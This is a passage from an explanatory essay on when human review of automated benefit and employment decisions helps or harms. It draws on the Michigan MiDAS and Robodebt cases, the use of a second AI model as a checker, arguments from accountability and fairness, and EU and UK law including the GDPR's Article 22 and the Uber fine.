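Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted work, and take a break or retrain when they miss planted errors. The invented agency could do much of this through its audit. If six officials split the 4,800 claims audited each year and decide them without seeing the model's answer, each would decide 800, which is about 16 days' work. Managers could also use the panel's answers to measure each official's accuracy without help, to within about two percentage points. They would notice if an official's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, which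 they usually wouldn't under ordinary review.

A small expert team still has to replace people who leave. New officials used to learn on easy claims, but the model now decides those. Working beside the AI may not teach them either, since the inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found more growths with AI but showed no clear improvement when they later worked without it. The agency would have to train recruits on past claims with known answers, then let them decide some new ones under supervision. This training costs money and produces no extra decisions, so managers may be tempted to cut it.

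### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Two governments automated accusations against benefit claimants and took years to put things right. Both systems followed simple, bad rules written by people and didn't use modern AI. We can therefore learn little from these cases about whether an accurate model needs a reviewer for each decision, but a lot about how errors are discovered and what it takes to stop them.

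Michigan's system, MiDAS, began looking for unemployment benefit fraud in October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence." When employers' wage records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 or 14 days, it recorded deliberate fraud. It did the same for some multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. It then demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could take tax refunds and have wages docked.

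The process lacked a human judgement about whether the person had meant to deceive anyone. Staff could still decide cases, but they used the same rules as the system. A consultant had advised the state to have an examiner review each decision the system recommended, although an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. The court also describes the fraud case against Patti Jo Cahoo, who had stopped claiming benefits. An examiner opened the case, but the agency still based its finding on her failure to answer a questionnaire posted to an online account. It demanded $34,475, including a penalty of $28,380.

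Problems came to light as people appealed and sued. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), although it had begun growing before MiDAS. The state turned off automatic fraud decisions that August and required trained staff to review every potential fraud case.

The agency then rechecked the findings that nobody had appealed. It finished two years later, as the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported:

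| How the agency had decided the case | Cases rechecked | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from the first 22,427 cases rechecked. The fraud cases from this period involved 49,910 people, and the agency later said that about 40,000 had been wrongly accused. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The state refunded more than $20.8 million. It also paid $20 million to settle a lawsuit by about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). A court approved the settlement in January 2024, after nearly nine years of litigation.

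Case-by-case review would have helped, but not enough, because reviewers who apply a bad rule mostly repeat its mistakes. The agency reversed a much smaller share of the findings that had gone to an investigator, although those may have been different kinds of cases. It still reversed almost half of them.

An audit would have exposed the failure quickly. With 85% of the computer's findings wrong, a random sample of 20 would have contained about 17 errors. Auditors would have needed to contact the claimants and ask about intent, which might have taken a couple of weeks, and they would also have needed someone willing to act on the result.

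A better rule would have prevented most of the harm. MiDAS could have flagged overpayments and left a person to decide whether there was fraud, based on evidence of intent. This rule would not have fixed the system's data problems, such as assigning wages to weeks when the claimant had not earned them.

Michigan allowed appeals through several levels, up to the state courts, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals upheld the fraud finding, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But people had 30 days to appeal, and many did not learn of the accusation in time. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases, compared with 62,784 that nobody appealed. If the notices had reached people, appeals could have protected many more of them, but each person would still have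 had to fight a finding that the state should never have made.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had received too much welfare between mid-2015 and November 2019. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to estimate their income for each fortnight, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel* explains. If the estimate differed from what the person had reported, the scheme automatically raised a debt.

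Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Their yearly income was A$26,000, so averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 when they earned nothing. The missing human step was to check the person's actual earnings in each fortnight, for example from payslips, before demanding money.

The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them, as AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports. A class action was settled for A$1.2 billion, and in 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based on averaging.

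Early evidence might have stopped the system in Michigan, but Australian officials had evidence and continued anyway. Their scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but it continued until 2019. The later public inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions about whether it was legal.

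An audit would therefore probably have added one more warning for officials to ignore. An appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the department could keep using the same method on everyone else. Reviewers who only checked the arithmetic would have approved the debts, because the division was correct. Reviewers with payslips could have stopped many of them, but the department would then have been following a better rule, to raise no debt without evidence of fortnightly income, and that rule alone would have prevented most of the harm. An audit or appeal could have limited the harm only if a bad result had obliged the department to stop using the method.

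### Bringing review back

An agency can turn off automatic decisions quickly, as Michigan did in August 2015, but undoing their effects takes much longer. The state spent two years rechecking cases, and Bridge Michigan reported that a replacement for MiDAS would cost $78 million and take two years to put into operation. Australia's government said after the inquiry that it had created thousands of permanent public service jobs to put "the 'human' back into human services."

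An agency needs staff who can take over if it has to stop using the model. The invented agency decides about 400 claims each working day. If it has kept a team of six officials, they can decide about 300 a day. After four weeks, about 2,000 claimants would be waiting for a decision, and more if the team also had to recheck old decisions. Hiring and training three more officials could take months.

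An agency that ends human review also needs records that let people check past decisions. Carr writes that when people in Michigan challenged the fraud claims, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them. An agency that keeps only the model's final answers would have to collect the documents again before anyone could check a decision. By then, employers may have closed and claimants may have moved away. The agency can avoid this by storing the same records it keeps for training, along with the rules in force that day, for every decision.

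Someone must also have the authority to stop the system. If that requires permission from the managers who promised the savings, those managers have a reason to wait for more evidence. The invented agency could let its head of audit suspend automatic refusals for up to a month without asking anyone. It could then pay the affected claimants provisionally and recover the money later if necessary. The agency would lose some money to wrong payments, but officials would have time to find the fault without leaving people with no income.

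Returning to full human review may not be the best emergency plan. If the fault came from an update, the agency could go back to the previous version of the model. If it came from a new rule, officials could take over only the claims that the rule affects. A yearly drill, in which officials decide every new claim without the model for one day, would show whether these plans work. Managers would learn how many claims the officials finished, which passwords no longer worked and who had forgotten the rules.

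### A second model as the reviewer

A second AI model could check every decision without getting tired or bored. If each check cost 10 cents, the invented agency could check all 100,000 claims for $10,000 a year, compared with $2 million for human review at the $20 per claim assumed earlier. There is some evidence that AI can find errors without human help. Ghanem reports that in a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 security flaws that the organisers had planted in software, at about $152 per task.

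The difficulty is that the second model may miss the same errors that the first one makes. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from research on software reliability:

share of decisions with an uncaught error = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when both models do badly on the same cases. Suppose that two years after launch, the first model makes 820 of its 1,000 errors on the 10,000 hardest claims and 180 on the other 90,000. If the second model would miss 70% of errors on the hard claims and 10% on the rest, 574 errors would get through on the hard claims and 18 on the others, a total of 592. The second model's miss rate averages 16% across all claims, so multiplying the averages would give an estimate of only 160.

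Ghanem cites evidence that models share errors. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so using one model to check another could become less effective over time. Other researchers found that AI judges favour their own writing. Buying the second model from another company may not help much, because both companies probably trained their models on much the same public text. People share errors too. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

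A second model can also overturn correct decisions. In the example, it catches 408 of the first model's 1,000 errors. If it also wrongly flagged 0.5% of correct decisions, or 495 claims, letting it replace the first model's answers would raise total errors to 1,087.

Comparing the models works better as a way of choosing claims for people to check. Officials would check the 903 claims on which the models disagree, almost half of which would be wrong. At their usual rates, they would correct 245 errors and add 10, leaving 765 in total. That is slightly more than the 692 that remain if they review the 10,000 least confident claims, but they would check less than a tenth as many claims. These figures depend on the invented model's accuracy, and an agency would have to measure the accuracy of its own model.

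Measuring the detection rate requires a set of known errors, as it does with human reviewers. In Jarmak's example, 2% of cases are defective. A random sample of 100 therefore contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Checks of a different kind are less likely to share the first model's errors. Ordinary software could recalculate a claimant's income from payroll records and flag any claim where the model's figure differs. A badly worded document would not affect its calculation, but it could apply only the rules programmers had written into it.

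Neither kind of check would have protected people from Robodebt if it had followed the scheme's own rules. A second model told to average yearly income would have confirmed the debts, and a calculator would have correctly divided that income by 26. Ghanem concludes that technical checks can supply much of the independence that human reviewers now provide, but people still have to decide what the rules should require, answer for the results, and be able to stop the system when all its internal checks may be wrong.

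## Reasons for human review that do not depend on accuracy

Suppose the invented agency's model improves until it makes fewer errors than any official, so that officials who check its decisions mostly add mistakes. Accuracy would then no longer be a reason to check each decision. Some people would still object to a machine cutting off a disabled person's income, because they care about who makes the decision, explains it and is responsible for it.

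Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that a person in an automated process may have:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and decisions that don't suit the case |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected |
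| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks |
| Friction | Slow the system down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job |
| Interface | Help people use the system and understand its answers |

Only the corrective role is mainly about accuracy, and a lawmaker might want some of the others even if they led to more errors. But Crootof and colleagues find that lawmakers rarely state which role they have in mind, and unless they do, nobody can tell whether the person is succeeding. An official who explains refusals, for example, needs time with claimants, while one meant to stop a failing system needs the authority to switch it off.

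Some of the roles are poor reasons for human review of benefit claims. Making a person approve each trade could reduce the risks of high-frequency trading by slowing it down, but a claimant with no income gains nothing from waiting. Keeping reviewers employed helps them but may hurt the people whose cases they decide.

### Someone to answer for the decision

One argument for human review is that a person must be responsible for each decision. If someone loses their home because of a wrong refusal, somebody should have to explain the mistake, put it right and, if they were careless, face a penalty. Punishing a model would be pointless because it has no job or reputation to lose. Managers might also hand unpopular decisions to a model to avoid blame.

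The conclusion also depends on the reviewer controlling the outcome. Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold reviewers responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Officials at the invented agency have about ten minutes for each claim and no say over the model or the rules. Two years after launch, nine officials reviewing every claim at their usual rates would miss 400 of the model's errors a year, so each would approve about 44 wrong decisions made by somebody else's system.

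The researcher M.C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator in an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed or bought it.

Crootof and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max. Two crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. Boeing had misled the regulator about that system, so the pilots' training materials did not explain it properly. It had also rejected a warning light that would have told pilots when the system failed to activate.

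Government agencies can shift blame in a similar way. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that oversight rules move responsibility from an agency's leaders to its frontline staff. For example, an algorithm helps Austria's employment service decide what support job seekers get. The service promoted it as objective and precise, but when the public became concerned, called it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review. An agency that buys an algorithm can take credit when it does well and blame the reviewer when it does badly. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also warns against scapegoating reviewers, since the causes of failure are often outside their control.

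Nevada's unemployment referees could face this problem. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) quotes a description of the state's plan, under which a referee who disagrees with the AI's draft has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy. The ruling goes out under the referee's name whether or not they revise the draft. The investigations could reveal faults in the AI, but they also make disagreeing more trouble than agreeing.

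The argument from accountability therefore supports holding a named senior official responsible more than it supports having someone sign every claim. At the invented agency, this could be the person who chose the model, sees the audits and can stop the system. That person would answer publicly for the model's errors and for how quickly the agency corrected them. Other officials would answer for decisions they made themselves, such as rulings on appeals. But a senior official who answers for 100,000 decisions will know nothing about most of them, so a claimant also needs someone who will look at the individual case.

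### Reasons and a hearing

Crootof and colleagues argue that people can accept a legal system as legitimate only if they get to tell their own side of the story. To do that, they need to know the case against them, so a decision-maker owes them reasons and a chance to reply. Automated systems often cannot give satisfying reasons, so a person should be there to give them and to listen.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that this establishes a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he points out that human minds are opaque too, and that governments often act without giving reasons. The US Supreme Court, for example, usually gives none when it declines to hear a case. Huq adds that an automated decision has reasons behind it, because designers chose what the model should predict and which facts it should use.

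This last reply does not help a claimant much, because knowing why designers gave the model access to bank statements does not tell someone which deposit led to their refusal. But a human reviewer may not help either. Crootof and colleagues warn that reviewers who don't understand the basis for the system's recommendation can offer little more than rationalisations after the fact. In Nevada, the AI supplies the analysis and the referee may simply sign it, so a claimant could receive several pages of reasons that no person had worked out.

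Some people also believe that an automated decision is degrading because it reduces a person to their data. Huq replies that a human decision can be worse. The claimant may have to reveal personal failings to a powerful stranger, who judges them in a few minutes and may dislike them. Some claimants would prefer the machine, which is a good reason to let people ask for human review instead of giving it to everybody.

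The practical reason for a hearing is that the claimant may have information the system lacks. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one discovered the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result.

Huq still objects to appeals as a general remedy. The people who appeal may be the better-off and better-informed rather than those with the strongest cases, and some will win appeals they should lose. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, the model wrongly refuses 800 people and rightly refuses 19,200 two years after launch. Suppose a tenth of each group appeals, and officials reverse 80% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones. The officials would then correct 64 errors and make 96 new ones.

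If half of the wrongly refused people appealed instead, officials would correct 320 errors and still add 96. With these figures, appeals reduce total errors if more than 15% of the wrongly refused appeal. The agency could encourage more of them to appeal by stating in every refusal letter which facts counted against the claimant and by taking appeals over the phone.

Green argues that a right to human review leaves it to people whom the decision has already harmed to seek a correction. Many don't know about the right or lack the means to use it, and a correction can take a long time. Huq would rather spend the money on testing and improving the system, so that everyone with the same problem benefits. The agency needs to do that too, but someone who has lost this month's rent money needs a correction before the next version of the model is ready.

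This argument supports giving reasons with each decision and offering an appeal to a person who can change it. Checking every claim beforehand would not achieve the same thing, because an official who approves a refusal after reading only the file has not listened to the claimant.

### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the accuracy argument for human judgement to "wear thin as technology evolves." They offer another one:

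1. In a democracy, the people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves.
2. A juror could one day be a defendant, but an AI cannot be.
3. Some judgements should therefore stay with people, even if an AI would make them better.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use the term role-reversibility for the condition that people who judge could have been in the place of the person they judge. Their main example is the criminal jury. Jurors who know they could have been the defendant are taking part in a community's judgement of itself. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson write that the legal system will not be ready for robot jurors until it has robot defendants.

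Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility, the possibility that judges and judged could change places, matters because of what it achieves. A system with AI judges might achieve the same ends in other ways. For example, if the purpose is to stop judges from being harsher than they would want others to be with them, lawmakers who are subject to the same rules could limit punishment. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would probably not accept this substitute, because they see keeping human judges as a duty, whatever the results. They and Ebrahimi Afrouzi disagree about whether role-reversibility is valuable in itself.

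The argument is weaker for benefits decisions than for jury trials. An official with a secure job could lose it and have to claim benefits, but this may seem unlikely. If role-reversibility is the aim, an appeal panel that includes former claimants would serve it better than a career official checking files.

Accusations of fraud are more like a criminal trial, because they condemn people for something they did. Even Huq thinks that machines should not make morally charged judgements and that statistics are a poor basis for blame. For example, a laptop's screen might be blue nine tenths of the time. Someone in another room can reasonably guess that it is blue, but only someone looking at it would believe otherwise if it were another colour.

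Suppose that 90% of claimants whose wage records conflict with their claims have lied (an invented figure). If the agency fined everyone with a conflicting record, it would usually be right, but it would also fine honest people whose employers had made a mistake. The fine would not deter lying, because nobody with a conflicting record could avoid it by telling the truth. To deter lying, the agency needs evidence of what each claimant did.

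Huq doesn't think this argument justifies a general right to a human decision, because a model can use evidence about an individual, a person can rely on statistics, and governments mostly use such models for prediction. But together with role-reversibility, the argument makes a good case for reviewing every fraud finding before it takes effect, with a person deciding whether the claimant meant to deceive, a judgement Michigan's system left out. Ordinary mistakes in calculating a benefit don't call for the same review.

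### Departing from a rule that fits badly

Suppose the invented agency gives claimants 30 days to return a form and its rules allow no exceptions. A claimant is unconscious in hospital for all 30 days. The model applies the rule correctly and refuses the claim, but an official pays it anyway. Most people would think the official was right, but the agency has to count the payment as a wrong override because the rule required a refusal. An agency that judges officials only by their accuracy will discourage them from making exceptions.

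*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that role-reversibility makes mercy possible. It concludes that mercy cannot be automated, even in principle, because a machine cannot change places with the person it judges. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that people who defend automation by pointing to flaws in human judgement fail to account for the special moral and emotional considerations involved in decisions about people.

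Showing mercy is different from giving the model a missing fact. Crootof and colleagues describe a medical system that assumes a patient can have a blood transfusion, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A doctor can correct this mistake, but a developer could also correct it by adding the patient's beliefs to the system. In the hospital example, the model could have had every relevant fact and still refused the claim, because the rule was at fault.

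Huq considers mercy a weak basis for a right, since nobody is entitled to it. Discretion can also make treatment less equal. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found larger racial disparities. Green cites research in which judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

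These are good reasons to control discretion, but a system without any discretion would still refuse the hospital patient. The agency could let a small appeals team depart from a rule, require written reasons for each departure, and check whether some groups get fewer exceptions than others. If the team kept making the same exception, the agency could add it to the rules, so that claimants no longer had to find a sympathetic official. The people who most need an exception may be too ill to ask for one, so the agency should also escalate refusals when a file mentions something like a long hospital stay.

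Reviewing every decision would do little to help these people if officials could only check whether the model had followed the rules. The officials would see that the form was late and approve the refusal.

### New situations and people's values

Suppose claimants begin renting out their cars through an app, and the law doesn't specify whether the money counts as earnings. The model may classify the money with high confidence, but there is no right answer until someone with authority decides, so the agency can't calculate an error rate for these claims.

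Another argument for human involvement is that the agency's system is supposed to serve the values of the people who live under it, and records of past decisions can't show what those people would want in a situation they have never considered. When such a situation arises, somebody has to ask them.

A model trained on many people's judgements might predict what the public would want better than a single official could, since one official is not the public either. But people can change their minds when they discuss an unfamiliar case, so the agency would need to ask at least some of them to check the prediction. A prediction also lacks authority. If a government cancelled an election because a model had predicted the result, citizens would have a complaint even if the prediction was perfect.

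Jain and colleagues regard human feedback as critical for aligning AI with human values. But they say that as AI becomes better than people at a task, its work becomes harder for them to judge, and people's feedback may reward answers that only look good. One response is to have AI help people judge, for example by criticising another AI's answer. Jain and colleagues call the results promising but mixed. One AI critic did better than individual people, but people working with it did not do better than the critic alone.

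For a question of fact, that result is a reason to rely on the AI. It helps much less in deciding whether car rental should count as earnings, because there is no correct answer apart from what people decide. AI could still help them by showing how each possible rule would affect different claimants.

Huq recognises a related benefit in human decisions, which let the law develop as new cases arise. A model needs a fully specified goal, while lawmakers can deliberately leave some questions open. But Huq points out that a political system can provide other ways to revise the law. An elected legislature could decide how to treat car rentals, or the agency could consult the public and publish a rule.

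The argument therefore supports public control over the rules, with officials watching for cases the rules don't cover. Until the agency has a rule on car rentals, it should send those claims to people, however confident the model is. After that, the model can apply the rule.

### Review that makes a bad system look safe

Human reviewers may reassure people more than they should, whatever an agency's reason for keeping them. Green argues that oversight rules let governments adopt flawed algorithms because people assume a reviewer will catch the mistakes. People are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong, so the rules reduce public scrutiny without reliably reducing harm.

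Green's main example is a 2016 case in which a man named Loomis challenged the use of COMPAS, a risk score, in his sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to use the score as long as a judge made the decision and the score came with a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning confused, because there is no reason to use a score that may not change the sentence, and a list of warnings does not make a score reliable enough to change it. Green concludes that officials who don't trust an algorithm should improve it or stop using it.

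Review still helps at the invented agency, where officials reduce wrong decisions from 5,000 to 3,900 at launch. But if the agency merely announces that a person checks every claim, the public won't know that 3,900 wrong decisions remain. Publishing the error rate after review would make such false reassurance much harder.

Judging whether review is meaningful by how often reviewers disagree with the model can do more damage. Green describes official guidance under which a decision counts as fully automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. That would encourage reviewers to disagree with good models. If a model is wrong on 1% of claims and an official overrides 5% of its decisions, at least four out of five of those overrides must be wrong.

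### The people whom extra review harms

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that legal requirements for human involvement are strongest where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. If human involvement makes decisions worse, it does the most harm in these high-stakes cases.

The city of Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, according to Huq, it gave in to community pressure and went back to having people decide where to dig, and they found defective pipes far less often. Residents may have had good reasons to want more say over the work, but the city could have given them that without losing the model's accuracy.

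Two years after launch, reviewing every claim at the invented agency leaves 2,380 wrong decisions instead of 1,000. At the $20 per review and $1,000 per error assumed earlier, the reviews cost $2 million and the extra errors cost $1.38 million. To justify the reviews, the agency would have to believe that having an official approve each claim was worth about $3.4 million a year for reasons other than accuracy.

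An appeal system would cost much less. If half of the 800 wrongly refused people and a tenth of the 19,200 others appealed, officials would hear 2,320 cases. Even at a hypothetical $200 each, the hearings would cost $464,000, and total errors would fall to 776. Claimants who wanted to speak to someone could do so without making everyone else wait.

Even if a calculation of costs cannot override a right to a human decision, the extra people whom officials wrongly refuse have rights too. Huq borrows the legal scholar Adam Samaha's term "undue process" for procedures that do more harm than good to the people they are supposed to protect. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept worse results in certain areas of judgement, and a criminal trial is a plausible one. Worse results are much harder to justify in routine benefit calculations, especially to the people who lose money as a result.

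### Whether people think automated decisions are fair

Public opinion gives some support to human involvement. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people considered a decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. But people cared far more about whether someone had gathered the data for that decision or a third party had assembled it from elsewhere. An agency that wants claimants to trust its decisions might therefore do better to stop buying data about them than to add a reviewer.

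*AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges, which is called the human-AI fairness gap. The gap might be smaller if the AI judge gave people a hearing and explained its decisions clearly, because a fair procedure may be able to provide some of what people want from a human judge.

Research by the psychologist Tom Tyler links being heard by an official to greater willingness to obey the law afterwards, but Huq notes that other researchers have recently challenged the evidence. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may eventually call for AI to make them.

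Perceptions are also easy to manipulate. Crootof and colleagues point out that a person's involvement could make a decision seem more legitimate even if the reasons they give are wrong. If claimants trust a decision because an official signed it, but the official spent ten seconds reviewing it, the agency has misled them.

None of these studies settles whether people would find an automated benefit decision with a good appeal as fair as an official's decision. The invented agency could find out by randomly assigning half of its new claims to an official and the rest to the model, and giving anyone the model refused a named person to call. It would then ask refused claimants in both groups how fairly it had treated them. It should ask when they get the refusal letter and again after any appeal, because a right of appeal may seem much less fair to someone who has spent an hour on hold trying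 to use it.

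## What the law requires of human review, and whether any duty can expire

Suppose the invented agency is in an EU country. At launch, its officials check only the 10,000 claims its model is least confident about, because this leaves fewer wrong decisions than checking every claim. The agency may still be breaking the law on the other 90,000. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, and it has no exception for a lower error rate.

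Laws on human review differ most in when a person has to act:

| Law | What it requires | Kind of review | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A person takes a real part in significant decisions, unless an exception applies | Prior review, or an appeal under the main exceptions | Since May 2018 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | People can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Supervision | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
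| The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Someone affected by an automated decision can get a person to reconsider it | Appeal | Since 5 February 2026 |
| California's SB 947 | A person corroborates certain dismissals and disciplinary measures | Prior review | From July 2027 |

### Decisions by software alone

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators treat this as a ban, so nobody has to object before it applies. There are three exceptions:

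- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law that authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use health data and other sensitive information.

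A benefit agency would probably need a law authorising fully automated decisions, because claimants have no contract with it and their consent is hardly free if refusing means having no income. In Germany, Section 31a of Book X of the Social Code allows such decisions when there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The agency must also consider any important facts the claimant provides that the automated process would miss. This is close to selective automation, and a similar law could allow the invented agency's model to decide the 90,000 claims alone.

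An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by calling the model's output advice. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that when SCHUFA, a German company, scores a person's creditworthiness, producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A company that sells risk scores to a benefits office could therefore come under Article 22 even if officials sign the decisions.

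### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, but the complaint came from 171 French drivers through a human rights association, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

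The case covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for possible fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. The authority found that the software also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low.

Under Article 22, the authority found that the decisions were automated because there was a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French data protection regulator, CNIL. The decisions were significant because a driver with a blocked account could not earn money through Uber. The authority also found that Uber had broken Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions.

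Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could challenge them. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's worldwide 2025 turnover, which helps explain why it is so large.

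Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, the temporary ones remain a problem. A driver who can't work for three days may miss a rent payment, and a successful challenge afterwards would come too late. If the decision stands, an organisation can't justify automated suspensions by keeping them short or letting people dispute them later, unless one of the exceptions applies. Uber has stopped the practices the authority objected to but has appealed, and by October no court had made a final ruling.

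### When a reviewer's involvement is meaningful

The Dutch authority found no human involvement in these decisions, so it did not have to decide how much would have been enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had faced that question in April 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber suspected of fraud. Uber said its risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after the software flagged it. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown that these checks were much more than symbolic. The court also had no examples or figures for what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block.

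The barrister Jacob Turner (2023) points out that this reversed the lower court's finding on human review. The decisions counted as solely automated even though Uber said people had checked them. According to the law firm BDK Advokati, the court also found that Uber had wrongly refused requests from three of four drivers for details of the automated decisions.

Regulators, including the European Data Protection Supervisor and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, judge human involvement by the reviewer's authority, competence, time and information. Suppose software flags a driver for possibly taking a detour to raise the fare. A reviewer has authority if they can clear the driver themselves. A requirement to get a manager's approval first, which Michigan's consultant proposed for examiners, would weaken that authority.

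The reviewer also has to know what an ordinary trip looks like and what mistakes the software makes. Clearing 200 suspensions in an eight-hour day leaves less than two and a half minutes for each, which is hardly enough to study a route. Reviewers need to see the route, any road closures and the driver's explanation as well as the fraud score, because if they see only the score, they can do little except accept it.

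The Amsterdam case also suggests that an organisation should keep evidence that its reviewers affect decisions. Results from planted test cases could show that the review was real even in a month with few overrides. The organisation should also keep reviewers' reasons and any evidence they gathered, so a court could see what they did in an individual case.

But review can meet all these conditions and still add more errors than it removes, as it could at the invented agency two years after launch. The test under Article 22 is whether a person really took part in the decision, not whether they improved it.

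### Supervision under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it is malfunctioning, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although awareness alone may not protect them from it.

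Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. In most cases, neither article requires a person to approve each decision, but the oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. An official who audits a random sample of decisions, watches for drift and can suspend automatic refusals could help satisfy these rules.

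Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The rule makes sense where a false match could lead to an arrest, but two people looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake.

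None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so many AI tools for reading scans will fall under the later date.

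Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and the AI Act doesn't replace it. An agency could therefore supervise its model as the AI Act requires and still need either a person to take part in each decision or a law that allows the model to decide alone.

### Human intervention on request in the UK

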